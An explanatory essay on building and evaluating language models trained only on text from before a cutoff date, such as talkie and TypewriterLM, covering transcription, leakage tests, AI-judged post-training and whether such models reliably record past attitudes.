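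The cases people write down depend on the genre. Court records cover families who couldn't settle their differences. Advice columnists pick letters that make good reading, and people rarely write to them about decisions that suited everyone. Censors remove opinions more deliberately. German newspapers couldn't criticize the regime in 1943, so their support for it isn't evidence of what their readers believed. Forum moderators have far less power, but they also delete posts, and members learn what not to say.

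Text then has to survive. *On the transmission of texts* (2025) uses a simulation to study how medieval French stories about Charlemagne, King Arthur and the fall of Troy were copied and lost. Scholars arrange a story's surviving manuscripts in a family tree. According to the paper, losing a whole branch affects the diversity of what remains very differently from losing single copies scattered across the surviving branches. Text on the web can also be lost a branch at a time. When a forum for carers closes and nobody has saved it, a community's arguments disappear together, whereas few researchers would notice if the same number of posts were deleted at random from across the web.

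Digitization is the narrowest filter for old text. Polay and colleagues point out that much of what people wrote was never printed, much of what was printed has not been digitized, and most scanned handwriting has not been transcribed. Talkie's builders list books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law as their sources, which leaves out unpublished letters and diaries. Historians can sometimes work around such gaps, for example by using colonial ledgers to trace the lives of enslaved people. They do this by asking why a clerk recorded or omitted a name, since the ledgers contain hardly any opinions to count.

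Copyright makes the gaps larger for some periods than for others. Underwood and colleagues explain that the text available for training models peaks in the century before 1930, because publishing had grown by then and the law makes texts from before 1931 easy to use. A researcher may therefore find it easier to collect published opinions from 1925 than from 1975.

A small number of people also write most of the text on the web. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote about 80% of the tweets by American adults. Counting posts therefore mainly measures the views of that tenth. Counting each account once helps, but saved web pages often don't show which posts came from the same person.

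This matters less when a researcher compares two dates with the same filters. If a/b hasn't changed, it cancels out, and the odds of disapproval change by the same factor in the archive as in the population. But filters do change. *Framing the world*, a study of how China's mainstream media portrayed foreign states from 1950 to 2019, warns that a change in a collection's make-up or word frequencies can look like a change in what words mean. Similarly, if students replace the older members of a forum, its verdicts on care homes may change even though nobody has changed their mind.

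### Evidence that text tracks attitudes

Despite all these filters, text does follow some things that researchers can measure independently. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers (a vector) so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The team averaged the vectors of words such as "he" into a vector m for men, and those of words such as "she" into a vector f for women. The gender association of an occupation with vector w is then

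‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖,

where the bars stand for distance. The result is positive if the word for the occupation lies closer to the words for women.

In embeddings made from Google News, this score accounted for 46% of the variation in women's share of each occupation in 2015 (r² = 0.46, a correlation of about 0.68). The team repeated the comparison for each decade from 1910 to 1990, using a separate set of American text and census data from the time. The association was statistically significant in every decade. Its scale also hardly changed, despite large changes in publishing, so a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% female whichever decade the text came from.

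A census records who did which job, but not what people thought about it. To measure attitudes, Garg and colleagues used online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. These ratings matched the Google News associations better than employment figures did (r² of 0.66 against 0.41), and only the ratings remained significant when the team put both into one regression. So the news text followed people's beliefs about jobs more closely than it followed who actually held them, which supports using such text as a record of values.

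For earlier attitudes, Garg and colleagues used two studies, from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated how strongly they associated adjectives with men or women. For 230 of the adjectives, the ratings agreed with text from the same decade far better than chance would explain (p < 0.0002), though the p-value doesn't measure how close the agreement was. The ratings go back only to the 1970s. For earlier decades, the support comes from the census, and Garg and colleagues warn that text from 1910 may not fully reflect popular attitudes.

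The study also shows whose views can go missing. In 1910 the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". Those words presumably record what other Americans wrote about people with such names, and we can't learn from them what Asian Americans thought of their neighbours. The ethnic comparisons leave out Black Americans because the team identified groups by surname, and its lists for Black and White Americans were almost identical.

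Researchers who want to measure attitudes from before surveys often have no outside figures to check against. *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences* recommends choosing several stand-ins for each attitude, taking search words such as "care" and "support" from modern psychological questionnaires, and checking that the stand-ins agree. Devereaux (2026), in *Success Without Measure*, explains that this isn't enough, because a method of scoring text can perform well by its own criteria without measuring anyone's psychology, so a strong claim needs a test that the method could fail. The words on two lists might both become more common over a decade because publishers brought out more religious books, even if attitudes hadn't changed. Garg and colleagues' comparison with the census is a better test, because the census figures could have differed from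 their results. However, it tested gender and occupations, so the rater's employer would need a new test for care homes.

Surveying old people today is probably no substitute for a record made when they were younger. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* compares text from each decade of the twentieth century with word associations that 88,722 people of different ages gave between 2011 and 2018. It finds that people keep updating what words mean to them throughout their lives. The finding is about words, not values, but it suggests that someone who was thirty in 1960 may not answer a survey in 2015 as they would have in 1960.

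### Where text and surveys disagree

Agreement between text and a survey can be uninformative when it follows from who wrote the text. *Attitudes Toward Multilingualism in Luxembourg* compares reader comments on the news site RTL.lu with a questionnaire about the Luxembourgish language. The comments supported the questionnaire on many points, including the use of Luxembourgish in everyday writing, which 92% of respondents reported at least somewhat. But everyone who comments in Luxembourgish writes it, so the comments would have matched that result even if most of the country never wrote the language.

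On another question, about 61% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they would write more in Luxembourgish in future, and 31% had no view either way. The researchers searched the comments for words connected with writing and the future, but the search returned related verbs and names of languages, and nothing about anyone's intentions.

Text and surveys sometimes contradict each other. In 2013 the Pew Research Center compared Twitter reactions to a series of political events with its own national polls. After a federal court ruled in 2012 that California's ban on same-sex marriage was unconstitutional, tweets were mostly favourable, but more of the public was unhappy with the ruling than happy. On other events, Twitter was more conservative than the public. The difference evidently depends on the subject, so a company that learned how far a forum's members differed from the public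 on divorce couldn't use the same correction for their views on care homes.

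## How models are trained only on text from before a cutoff date

If the care-home rater's employer told a present-day chatbot to answer as if it were 2021, its answers might still reflect later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that such instructions don't reliably remove this knowledge, especially when it bears on a question only indirectly. People who build data-cutoff models therefore start with an untrained model and try to control all the text that goes into it.

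Talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff, is a well-documented example. Its builders collected old print, transcribed it, removed any later text they could find, trained a base model on the rest and then taught it to converse. Modern influence can enter at any stage, but it does the most harm to a record of values when the model is taught to converse.

### Transcribing old print

Levine and colleagues took their text from collections such as Institutional Books and the Internet Archive. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of it had to be transcribed from paper. The usual tool is optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of pages into text. Conventional OCR software works well only on clean scans with simple layouts. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, it rendered the Emerald City as "Emerald Cit4", and it made much worse errors in other lines.

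To measure how much OCR errors hurt performance, the team trained some models on conventional OCR text and others on human transcriptions of the same pre-1931 works. With the same amount of computing, the models trained on OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on transcriptions. Cleaning the OCR text with simple pattern-matching rules raised this to about 70%.

Newer transcription software, which uses AI models that handle images as well as text, makes fewer mistakes. But Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts. They are developing their own "vintage" OCR system to transcribe the whole collection again.

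Filters that remove badly transcribed text may favour some opinions over others, even if bad transcription itself doesn't obviously do so. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of its training text comes from Harvard's books, of which they kept only volumes with OCR quality scores above 92. Cheap pamphlets on bad paper probably score lower than well-made books, so a filter like this may remove the opinions of people who couldn't afford good printing.

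In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected Polish text from 1800 to 1918, mostly issues of periodicals, and tried to correct a sample by hand. Kocur could not correct 45% of the sampled passages, though only 0.68% of characters were wrong where the text was legible.

### Removing text from after the cutoff

A scan of an old book often contains newer text, such as a library's catalogue notes or a modern editor's introduction, and some documents are newer than their labelled dates. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to catch such material by looking for anachronistic n-grams (short runs of words). It missed some, so Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936, list New Deal laws, and give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

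Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to likely sources. The model could give the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, 1918, probably because of a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The catalogue can date a volume in such a series by the year the series started, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter.

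Dating is harder when the catalogue has no dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, wanted to train a model on classical Chinese from before 1840, using collections whose files give at best a dynasty. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort most of the books by date from their titles, categories and first 160 characters. Claude supplied only labels, so none of its prose entered the training text. A later search still found at least four books probably written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

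A filter can also be too strict. Deleting every Polish document that mentions a year after 1918 would remove a humorous story from 1905 that is set in 1953, and a report of a loan from 1908 with repayments until 1968. It would also remove an encyclopedia in which the OCR software had read 1289 as 1989. Kocur avoided these errors by requiring several signs of a late date before deleting a document. But one library had classified its books by the literary period of the original work, so 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s got through. Kocur estimates that later text from that library makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the collection.

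Text leaked from after the cutoff can contain judgments as well as facts, though a small amount, such as some late Proust, won't give a model of 1918 modern liberal values. TypewriterLM generated an answer crediting the Civil Rights Act with having "expanded freedom of choice", which is an opinion about segregation from well after the model's 1913 cutoff. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests may miss leaked social values, because finding them would require drawing out specific responses and judging each one.

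### Pretraining, and what leakage tests can detect

Pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, requires a lot of text, so the shortage of old text limits how large the model can usefully be. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Kocur cites as the best use of a fixed computing budget. At about the same ratio, Kocur's 6.75 billion Polish tokens are enough for only 349 million parameters. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model of around 50 billion parameters.

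To measure how much training on old text reduces a model's ability, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computing on FineWeb, a collection of recent web text. Talkie did worse than its twin on average. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. On a test of everyday common sense, Luo and colleagues found talkie's base model about level with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. Neither model is likely to give subtle advice about a family dilemma.

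One way to test a finished model for leakage is to measure how well it predicts descriptions of dated events. For a description that is B bytes long and to which the model gives probability p, the surprisal in bits per byte is

−log₂(p) / B.

If a model's cutoff is real, its surprisal should be higher for events after that date. Luo and colleagues tested this with 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025. The surprisal of Talkie's base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat across the decades.

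This shows that talkie's training text is mostly old, but an average over hundreds of events can't rule out a few modern documents. Liu measured the Chinese model's surprisal on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled after 1914, and compared it with a modern model's. The ratio between the two was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For four modern models scored in the same way, the ratio changed by at most about 1%. But none of Liu's tests of the Chinese model detected the late text that the search of the books had already found.

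Surprisal is also an imprecise guide to the exact cutoff year. In Liu's model it begins to climb well before 1840, because the court chronicles in the training text stop at 1820. Liu trained smaller models with and without the later court records. Adding these records reduced the rise from 33% to 16%, and the two models diverged from the 1820s on, where the added records begin. The test therefore measures which periods the sources cover, and a gap in the sources can look like a cutoff.

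Another way to test whether a model knows about events after its cutoff is to ask about each event and check whether the answer adds any correct information that wasn't in the question. Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930. It added correct information for 0.9% of them, but never also gave the correct year.

These low figures partly reflect a weak memory. If the training text covers a share c of later events, and the model can recall a share r of the events its text covers, the test records leakage of

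ℓ = c × r.

Talkie could add something correct about only 53.3% of the events from before its cutoff. Using that as r gives c = 0.009 / 0.533, or about 1.7%. The real share is probably higher, since an event that entered the training text through a single footnote is harder to recall than one that newspapers covered for years. The stricter test, which also requires the right year, detected no leakage in talkie, although talkie's builders had already reported some.

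### Post-training by a present-day AI

A base model given the son's letter about his mother might answer it, but it might also continue the letter or produce the next advertisement on the page. On the same test, talkie's base model gave the right year and some correct detail for 2.9% of events before its cutoff. After post-training, the conversational version did so for 34.5%.

Levine and colleagues wanted to avoid ordinary post-training data, so they began by taking questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. This kept modern text out, but it also favoured a particular kind of writer. People who wrote etiquette manuals wanted to tell others how to behave, and many of their readers presumably needed the advice because they behaved differently.

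The old books didn't teach talkie to follow instructions well enough. So the team wrote a range of new prompts by machine, had talkie answer them and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers. Their training method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to a prompt x. If y⁺ is the answer the judge prefers and y⁻ is the other one, training lowers

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

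Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a fixed copy used as a baseline. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model may move from the copy. Training lowers this quantity by making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

The formula doesn't take into account why the judge preferred an answer. Suppose talkie writes two replies to the son. One tells him that his duty is to take his mother into his home, and the other tells him to ask her what she wants. The judge's task is to rate how well each reply follows the instruction, but it might rate the second higher because it fits present-day ideas about old people's autonomy. Training would then make talkie a little more likely to recommend asking her. If this happened across thousands of prompts, talkie would learn to give modern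 advice while still writing in old-fashioned English.

Claude's average rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during this training. Then the team had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie, selected among them and trained talkie on the selection. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this process, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in listicles. The team hadn't intended this, which suggests that a model also picks up preferences of the judge that its builders didn't ask for. Underwood and colleagues likewise find that no model they tested fully escapes a style common to language models. These findings concern style, and the effect on talkie's moral judgments might be smaller.

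Still, developers can easily push those judgments in a chosen direction. *talkie-box*, by N8Programs, describes another conversational model made from the same 1930 base. Its developer trained it on answers that Claude preferred and tuned it toward slightly more modern preferences, so it may adopt the views of a 1930s progressive. This is the developer's description rather than a measured result. But if two models with identical pretraining give different opinions about care homes, at least one model's opinions came from its post-training.

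This is a worse problem for a frozen reference than talkie's knowledge of Roosevelt. A wrong date is easy to notice and mostly irrelevant to the care of elderly parents. But the rater's assistant may be a Claude model or something similar. If years of working with it have changed her standards, and a related model has shifted talkie's in the same direction, she and talkie will agree, and her employer would take that as evidence that her standards hadn't changed.

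Luo and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM, restricted the answers much more tightly. They based each answer on a passage from before 1913. It could use only words from that passage or from a short list of common words such as "the" and "thou", apart from small repairs for things like OCR errors. A program discarded any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus then wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked the results for modern knowledge. For a larger set of 287,860 pairs, the team trained their own 1913 model to write the questions.

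A modern language model still selected which examples to keep. The rule also restricts vocabulary more reliably than opinion, since "ask your mother what she wishes" uses only words that a writer in 1913 had. But the answers stay close to what somebody wrote at the time, with little loss of quality. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a model of pre-1900 English that learned from answers written freely by modern language models.

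Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Göttlich and colleagues, who built it, aim to disturb the moral judgments from pretraining as little as possible during post-training, an approach they call "uncontaminated bootstrapping". That is the right aim for a fixed reference, but Luo and colleagues did not include Ranke-4B in their leakage tests, so those tests don't show whether Göttlich and colleagues achieved it. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to replace Claude with vintage base models as judges, so that no modern model does the judging.

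The employer could also do without post-training. A base model can't be relied on to answer the son's letter, but it gives a probability to any reply that someone else has written. If x is the letter, a is a reply that tells him to go ahead and b is a reply that tells him to ask his mother first, the employer can compute

log π(a|x) − log π(b|x).

A positive result means that the model assigns the first reply a higher probability. No modern AI influences the result, but it still depends on how the replies are worded. A long reply is less likely than a short one regardless of what it recommends, so the employer would need to test many matched pairs.

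| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training tokens | Language | Post-training | Leakage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | English | Old reference books, then Claude as judge and conversation partner | Some correct detail on 0.9% of later events |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | Not stated by Luo and colleagues | Aims to preserve judgments from pretraining | Not in the same test |
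| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion, used about 2.6 times | English | Answers limited to words from old passages | Some correct detail on 0.3% to 0.6% of later events |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion, going by its file name | English | Answers written by modern models | Some correct detail on 0.2% of later events |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 983 million | 1.24 billion, used about 4.8 times | Classical Chinese | None | Surprisal ratio 38% higher for later events |
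| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 47 to 349 million | 6.75 billion | Polish | None | Later vocabulary costs the largest model 3.1 more bits per byte |

Larger models of this kind are taking longer than planned. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a GPT-3-level successor to talkie and hoped to release it that summer. Their announcement still gave this plan in mid-September, and there was no public sign of the model by early October. talkie-lm's collection page, *talkie 13b*, lists the base model, the conversational version and the modern twin, all with 13 billion parameters.

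### Why builders stop at 1930

To find out whether AI has changed the rater's standards, her employer wants a record that stops at about the end of 2021. None of the models in the table has that cutoff. Talkie's training text stops more than ninety years earlier. If her answers about care homes differ from talkie's, the growth of pensions and professional nursing is a more likely reason than her AI assistant's influence.

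Model builders stop at 1930 mainly because of copyright. Levine and colleagues chose the end of that year because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. Copyright on American works of that age lasts 95 years, so builders have to wait a year to add each further year of books. Most of what people published in the two decades before ChatGPT will remain under copyright for most of this century.

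Training on copyrighted text isn't necessarily illegal. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, although its permanent library of pirated copies was not. But the right to train on a book doesn't include the right to distribute copies of it. This restriction matters more for a frozen reference than for an ordinary chatbot, because outsiders need to see the training text to check that nobody has secretly added anything to it.

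A 2021 cutoff is technically easier to apply than a 1930 cutoff. People typed the text into computers, so it has no OCR errors. Common Crawl's snapshots record when it saved each page, so nobody has to estimate a text's date from the dynasty it comes from. The twin model that talkie's builders trained on FineWeb for comparison comes close to what the employer needs. FineWeb consists of cleaned text from Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2013, so someone could repeat the twin's training with only the snapshots from before 2022.

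The computing would not be very expensive. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens at 6ND. For a model of talkie's size, that is

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²².

One of Nvidia's H100 chips can plausibly perform 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the training run takes about 14,000 chip-hours, which costs about $42,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Staff and failed runs would cost more than that, but a company that pays people to rate AI answers could still afford the total.

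Post-training such a model would still require care. The employer could copy TypewriterLM's method but replace the books from before 1913 with advice columns and forum replies saved before 2022. It should not use a chatbot as the judge.

### Models that already have a cutoff near 2021

It might not be necessary to train a new model, because some older models learned only from text collected before ChatGPT. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021. It learned from the Pile, which the group compiled in 2020 from web pages, books, court opinions, scientific papers and other sources. Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, came out in 2023, after ChatGPT, but also learned from the Pile. It is as suitable as GPT-J for a fixed record because the date of the text matters, not the date of the model's release.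 Pythia's developers also published the order of the training data and copies of the models saved during training.

BLOOM is much larger, with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an international collaboration, released it in July 2022 after training it on text in 46 human languages. For an employer with raters in several countries, this range of languages is an advantage over talkie and the Pile models, which are mostly limited to English.

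GPT-J, Pythia and BLOOM are base models, so no AI judge has affected the opinions in their output. Their weights have been public for years under licences that allow copying, so they are unlikely to disappear. BigScience also released BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. BigScience trained it on existing datasets for tasks such as answering questions and summarizing, so ChatGPT had no part in it. But many of those tasks need only a word or a sentence, so BLOOMZ tends to answer open questions just as briefly.

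The training text is harder to get than the weights. In 2023 the Danish group Rights Alliance had copies of the Pile taken down because its Books3 section contained pirated books. Others have since shared versions without the disputed material, but these differ from the text GPT-J and Pythia were trained on. BigScience openly released only part of BLOOM's training text. An employer who uses these models has to rely on the builders' account of some of the training text.

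The Pile also ends rather early, so it covers only the beginning of the pandemic. All these models are weak by the standards of 2026. They may lose track of who wants what in a complicated family, and we can learn little about the values of 2020 from a confused reply.

Meta's Llama 2 is a more capable candidate. Meta released it in July 2023 with up to 70 billion parameters and reports a pretraining cutoff of September 2022. The conversational version was also trained on later data, so only the base version would qualify. Meta has not published the pretraining text, so outsiders can't check the cutoff. Luo and colleagues cite research showing that the cutoff a developer reports often differs from the one inferred from the model's behaviour.

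Researchers in finance have built models with the most carefully controlled recent cutoffs. They want to test whether a model can predict share prices, but a model that has already learned what happened could recall the prices instead of predicting them. So they train a "chronologically consistent" series, with a separate model for each year trained only on text available by then. Kocur describes two such series. ChronoGPT has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT consists of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

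A yearly series can show how opinion changed over time, which a single model cannot. If versions from 2015 to 2021 already show opinion moving toward plain recommendations about care homes, the employer has less reason to blame the rater's assistant for the same shift in her views. But the models are small, and the largest in these yearly families has 4 billion parameters, according to Luo and colleagues. TiMaGPT was also trained only on Wikipedia and news, where few people write about their own mothers.

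Leakage tests need to change for a cutoff this recent. A correct answer about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 would show that a model with a 2021 cutoff had been trained on later text. But the employer's main worry is text written by AI, which needn't mention any event. A model could be trained on thousands of pages of chatbot advice to carers from 2023 and still fail every question about 2022. For these models, the date on which an archive saved each page is better evidence than any answer the model could give.

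## Tests of whether a data-cutoff model reports the judgments of its period

Even a model trained on no text from after its cutoff can misrepresent what people thought before then. The hope that such a model could be accurate comes from psychology. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed using models trained on old text as simulated participants in surveys and experiments. They wrote that the answers could, in principle, reflect the psychology of past societies.

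In Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum explained why models trained on historical text appeal to psychologists. Psychologists can't survey people from the past, so they infer their values from things like divorce records and the language of books. He suggested correcting for the elite bias of surviving text with what psychologists know about social class today. That correction would work only if class made the same difference then as it does now. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet given such a model a modern survey.

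Researchers have since tested whether models can recognize or write answers that fit a period, and one team has compared a model's moral judgments with old polls. These tests used models with much earlier cutoffs than the care-home rater's employer needs, but they give some idea of how far to trust the method.

### Recognizing an authentic answer and writing one

Underwood and colleagues based the 866 questions in their Chronologic test on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question names a context. One asks what a religious magazine published in New York in 1903 might have said about the fate of the soul after death. Others ask for a missing clause or for a line of dialogue from a novel. Getting the dialogue right can depend on knowing how young people spoke to their parents. Nearly all the right answers come from the texts. Each question also has three to seven wrong answers, some from other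 writers of the period and some from present-day language models.

They score models in two ways. The first doesn't require the model to write anything. For an answer with tokens x₁ to x_T, following a question q, they measure the average log-probability per token:

(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The average corrects for length, so the rater's employer could also use it to compare replies to the son's letter. The researchers then check whether the model ranks an authentic answer first and compute a Brier score, which rises when a model gives too little probability to right answers or too much to wrong ones. Talkie's base model has the lowest score, 0.1574, and its modern twin scores 0.1627.

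Both scores are probably close to chance. A common version of the Brier score for a question with K possible answers is

B = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k, and oₖ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that gave five answers equal probability would score 0.16. If Underwood and colleagues used this version, which fits the size of their numbers, even the best model does only slightly better than one that can't tell the answers apart.

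The models differ more clearly in the share of questions on which they rank an authentic answer first. The table gives these shares and the models' scores out of 100 for answers they wrote themselves.

| Model | Ranks authentic answer first: missing text | Ranks it first: generation tasks | Ranks it first: knowledge and inference | Writing score: missing text | Writing score: generation tasks | Writing score: knowledge and inference |
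|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Talkie, conversational | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Talkie's modern twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
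| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The most useful comparison is between talkie and its twin, because they differ mainly in their training text. On generation tasks, where the answer is a new passage or line of dialogue, talkie ranks an authentic answer first nearly twice as often as its twin does. So training on old text brings a model's probabilities closer to those of old writing.

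Much of that advantage may come from style. Underwood and colleagues note that many answers are long enough for style to determine which one a model rates as more likely, and modern models sometimes do worse than random guessing because they assign higher probability to modern prose. Talkie could therefore choose the right answer because of its older style, regardless of what it recommends.

On the harder questions, wrong answers written by language models beat the authentic answer 55% of the time when they were among the options, while reversed versions of the authentic answer beat it only 17% of the time. The low rate for reversed answers is encouraging, because approval and condemnation may differ by a single "not", but a model could also reject a reversed sentence because it reads oddly. Passages from other real sources beat the authentic answer 37% of the time. Some of these came from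 people who held different views, so models often fail to identify whose opinion the question asks for.

Talkie's training data may also include some of the answers. Its builders used Institutional Books, the same collection Underwood and colleagues started from when they chose their texts. Underwood and colleagues checked four other models for memorization by having them fill in obscure names from 16 of the books, and the models got none right in 240 attempts.

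### Why the rankings differ

In the second kind of scoring, the model writes an answer and a Claude model judges it. For the 520 simpler questions, the judge only decides whether the answer is at least as good as an authentic one. The other 346 include all the generation tasks, and for these the judge compares the answer with each of the right and wrong answers in turn. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the results into a strength θ for each answer, so that

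P(answer i beats answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The researchers then convert the gap between a model's answer and the authentic ones into a score, scaled so that authentic answers average 90.

In one question, GPT-4o was asked what an American military engineer writing in 1861 would have said about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. It answered that both would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further". The answer scored 16, probably because an engineer in 1861 couldn't have been so sure of the outcome.

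Six human readers also judged 90 pairs of answers, many of them close. They agreed with the automatic ranking 68.9% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. Underwood and colleagues estimate that each 10-point gap between two models' scores adds five percentage points to the chance that a reader will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. Readers would therefore prefer GPT-5.6's answer to the conversational talkie's about 69% of the time, a smaller advantage than their scores of 71.7 and 32.9 might suggest. Talkie's score may even have been raised by its training, which used Claude's ratings. The researchers did not score Anthropic's own models because they would first have had to validate a different judge.

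The two rankings differ because they reward different abilities. To write a good answer, a model has to follow the instructions, infer what the context implies and produce at least one suitable passage. GPT-5.6 is much better at this than talkie, and was also trained on what later historians wrote about the period. A model does well on probabilities if it assigns higher probability to the period's actual sentences than to the alternatives, which doesn't require following instructions.

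For a record of values, the probabilities matter more. The employer wants to know whether people in 2021 would usually have told the son to ask his mother first, and a single convincing paragraph in favour of asking her doesn't show how common that advice was. GPT-5.6 also can't serve as a record free of AI influence, however well it writes.

A model can score high on writing tasks without taking much account of whose view the question asks for. When Underwood and colleagues paired the questions with the wrong contexts, GPT-5.4's score on generation tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The right contexts help, but the model kept about four-fifths of its score without them.

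Still, talkie's poor writing matters, because a model that misunderstands the son's letter may give the replies probabilities that depend mostly on their phrasing. Underwood and colleagues suggest an experiment close to what the employer needs, in which a researcher takes advice from a 1910 conduct book and measures how the probability a model gives that advice changes with the stated date, country or genre. They conclude that no model they tested scores well enough to provide a firm foundation for this experiment.

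### Modern models told to write as if from the past

Prompting a capable modern model to write as if from the past would cost much less than training a model only on text from that period, but prompts don't reliably remove the modern model's later knowledge. Göttlich and colleagues compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the war that followed.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*) tested whether language models can imitate period prose, using passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They asked GPT-4o to continue each passage in the same style, then used a program to estimate when each continuation was written. They compared these estimates with those for real passages, using a measure that equals 0 when two sets of dates have the same distribution. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after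 seeing one example of period prose and 0.350 after seeing twenty, so more examples didn't help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, worked better. After the team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about two thousand passages, it scored 0.002. But the dating program could detect only whether prose sounded old, so the researchers made a harder test. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beri-beri, which many writers then blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these, leaving out the passages they would test it on. Then they showed experts four answers to each question and asked which one came from the period.

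| Source of the answer | Share of experts' choices |
|---|---|
| Real passage from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

If the experts couldn't tell the difference, real passages would have received only 25%. But the experts were wrong nearly half the time, which shows how hard it is to check a model's account of a past period by reading it. In an earlier attempt, the team asked three experts to judge whether single answers were plausible for 1914. The experts found this difficult, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to be believable. An employer who asked present-day staff whether a model "sounds like 2021" would have the same problem, and AI might also have affected the staff's memories of 2021.

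Models have improved a lot since then. In the Chronologic test, the program that estimates dates usually places GPT-6 Astra's prose within four years of the target. But Underwood and colleagues find that recent models exaggerate the ways in which old prose departs from present-day norms. Women in the models' fiction, for instance, may be too pious. This is a serious fault in a record of values, because anyone who compares present judgments with the output of such a model will find more change than took place.

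### What year a model speaks for

A model with a 1930 cutoff may not answer as if it were 1930. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked one such model, talkie, 100 times what year it was. The median answer was about 1860. When asked who was president, its answer was sometimes Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and once James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him.

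Breen suggests that post-training is partly responsible. Talkie learned to converse from books such as an 1859 etiquette manual, so the conversational version resembles a late Victorian more than its base model does. When he asked it 70 times about its age, profession and home, it usually described a man with an occupation such as physician or journalist, often living in London.

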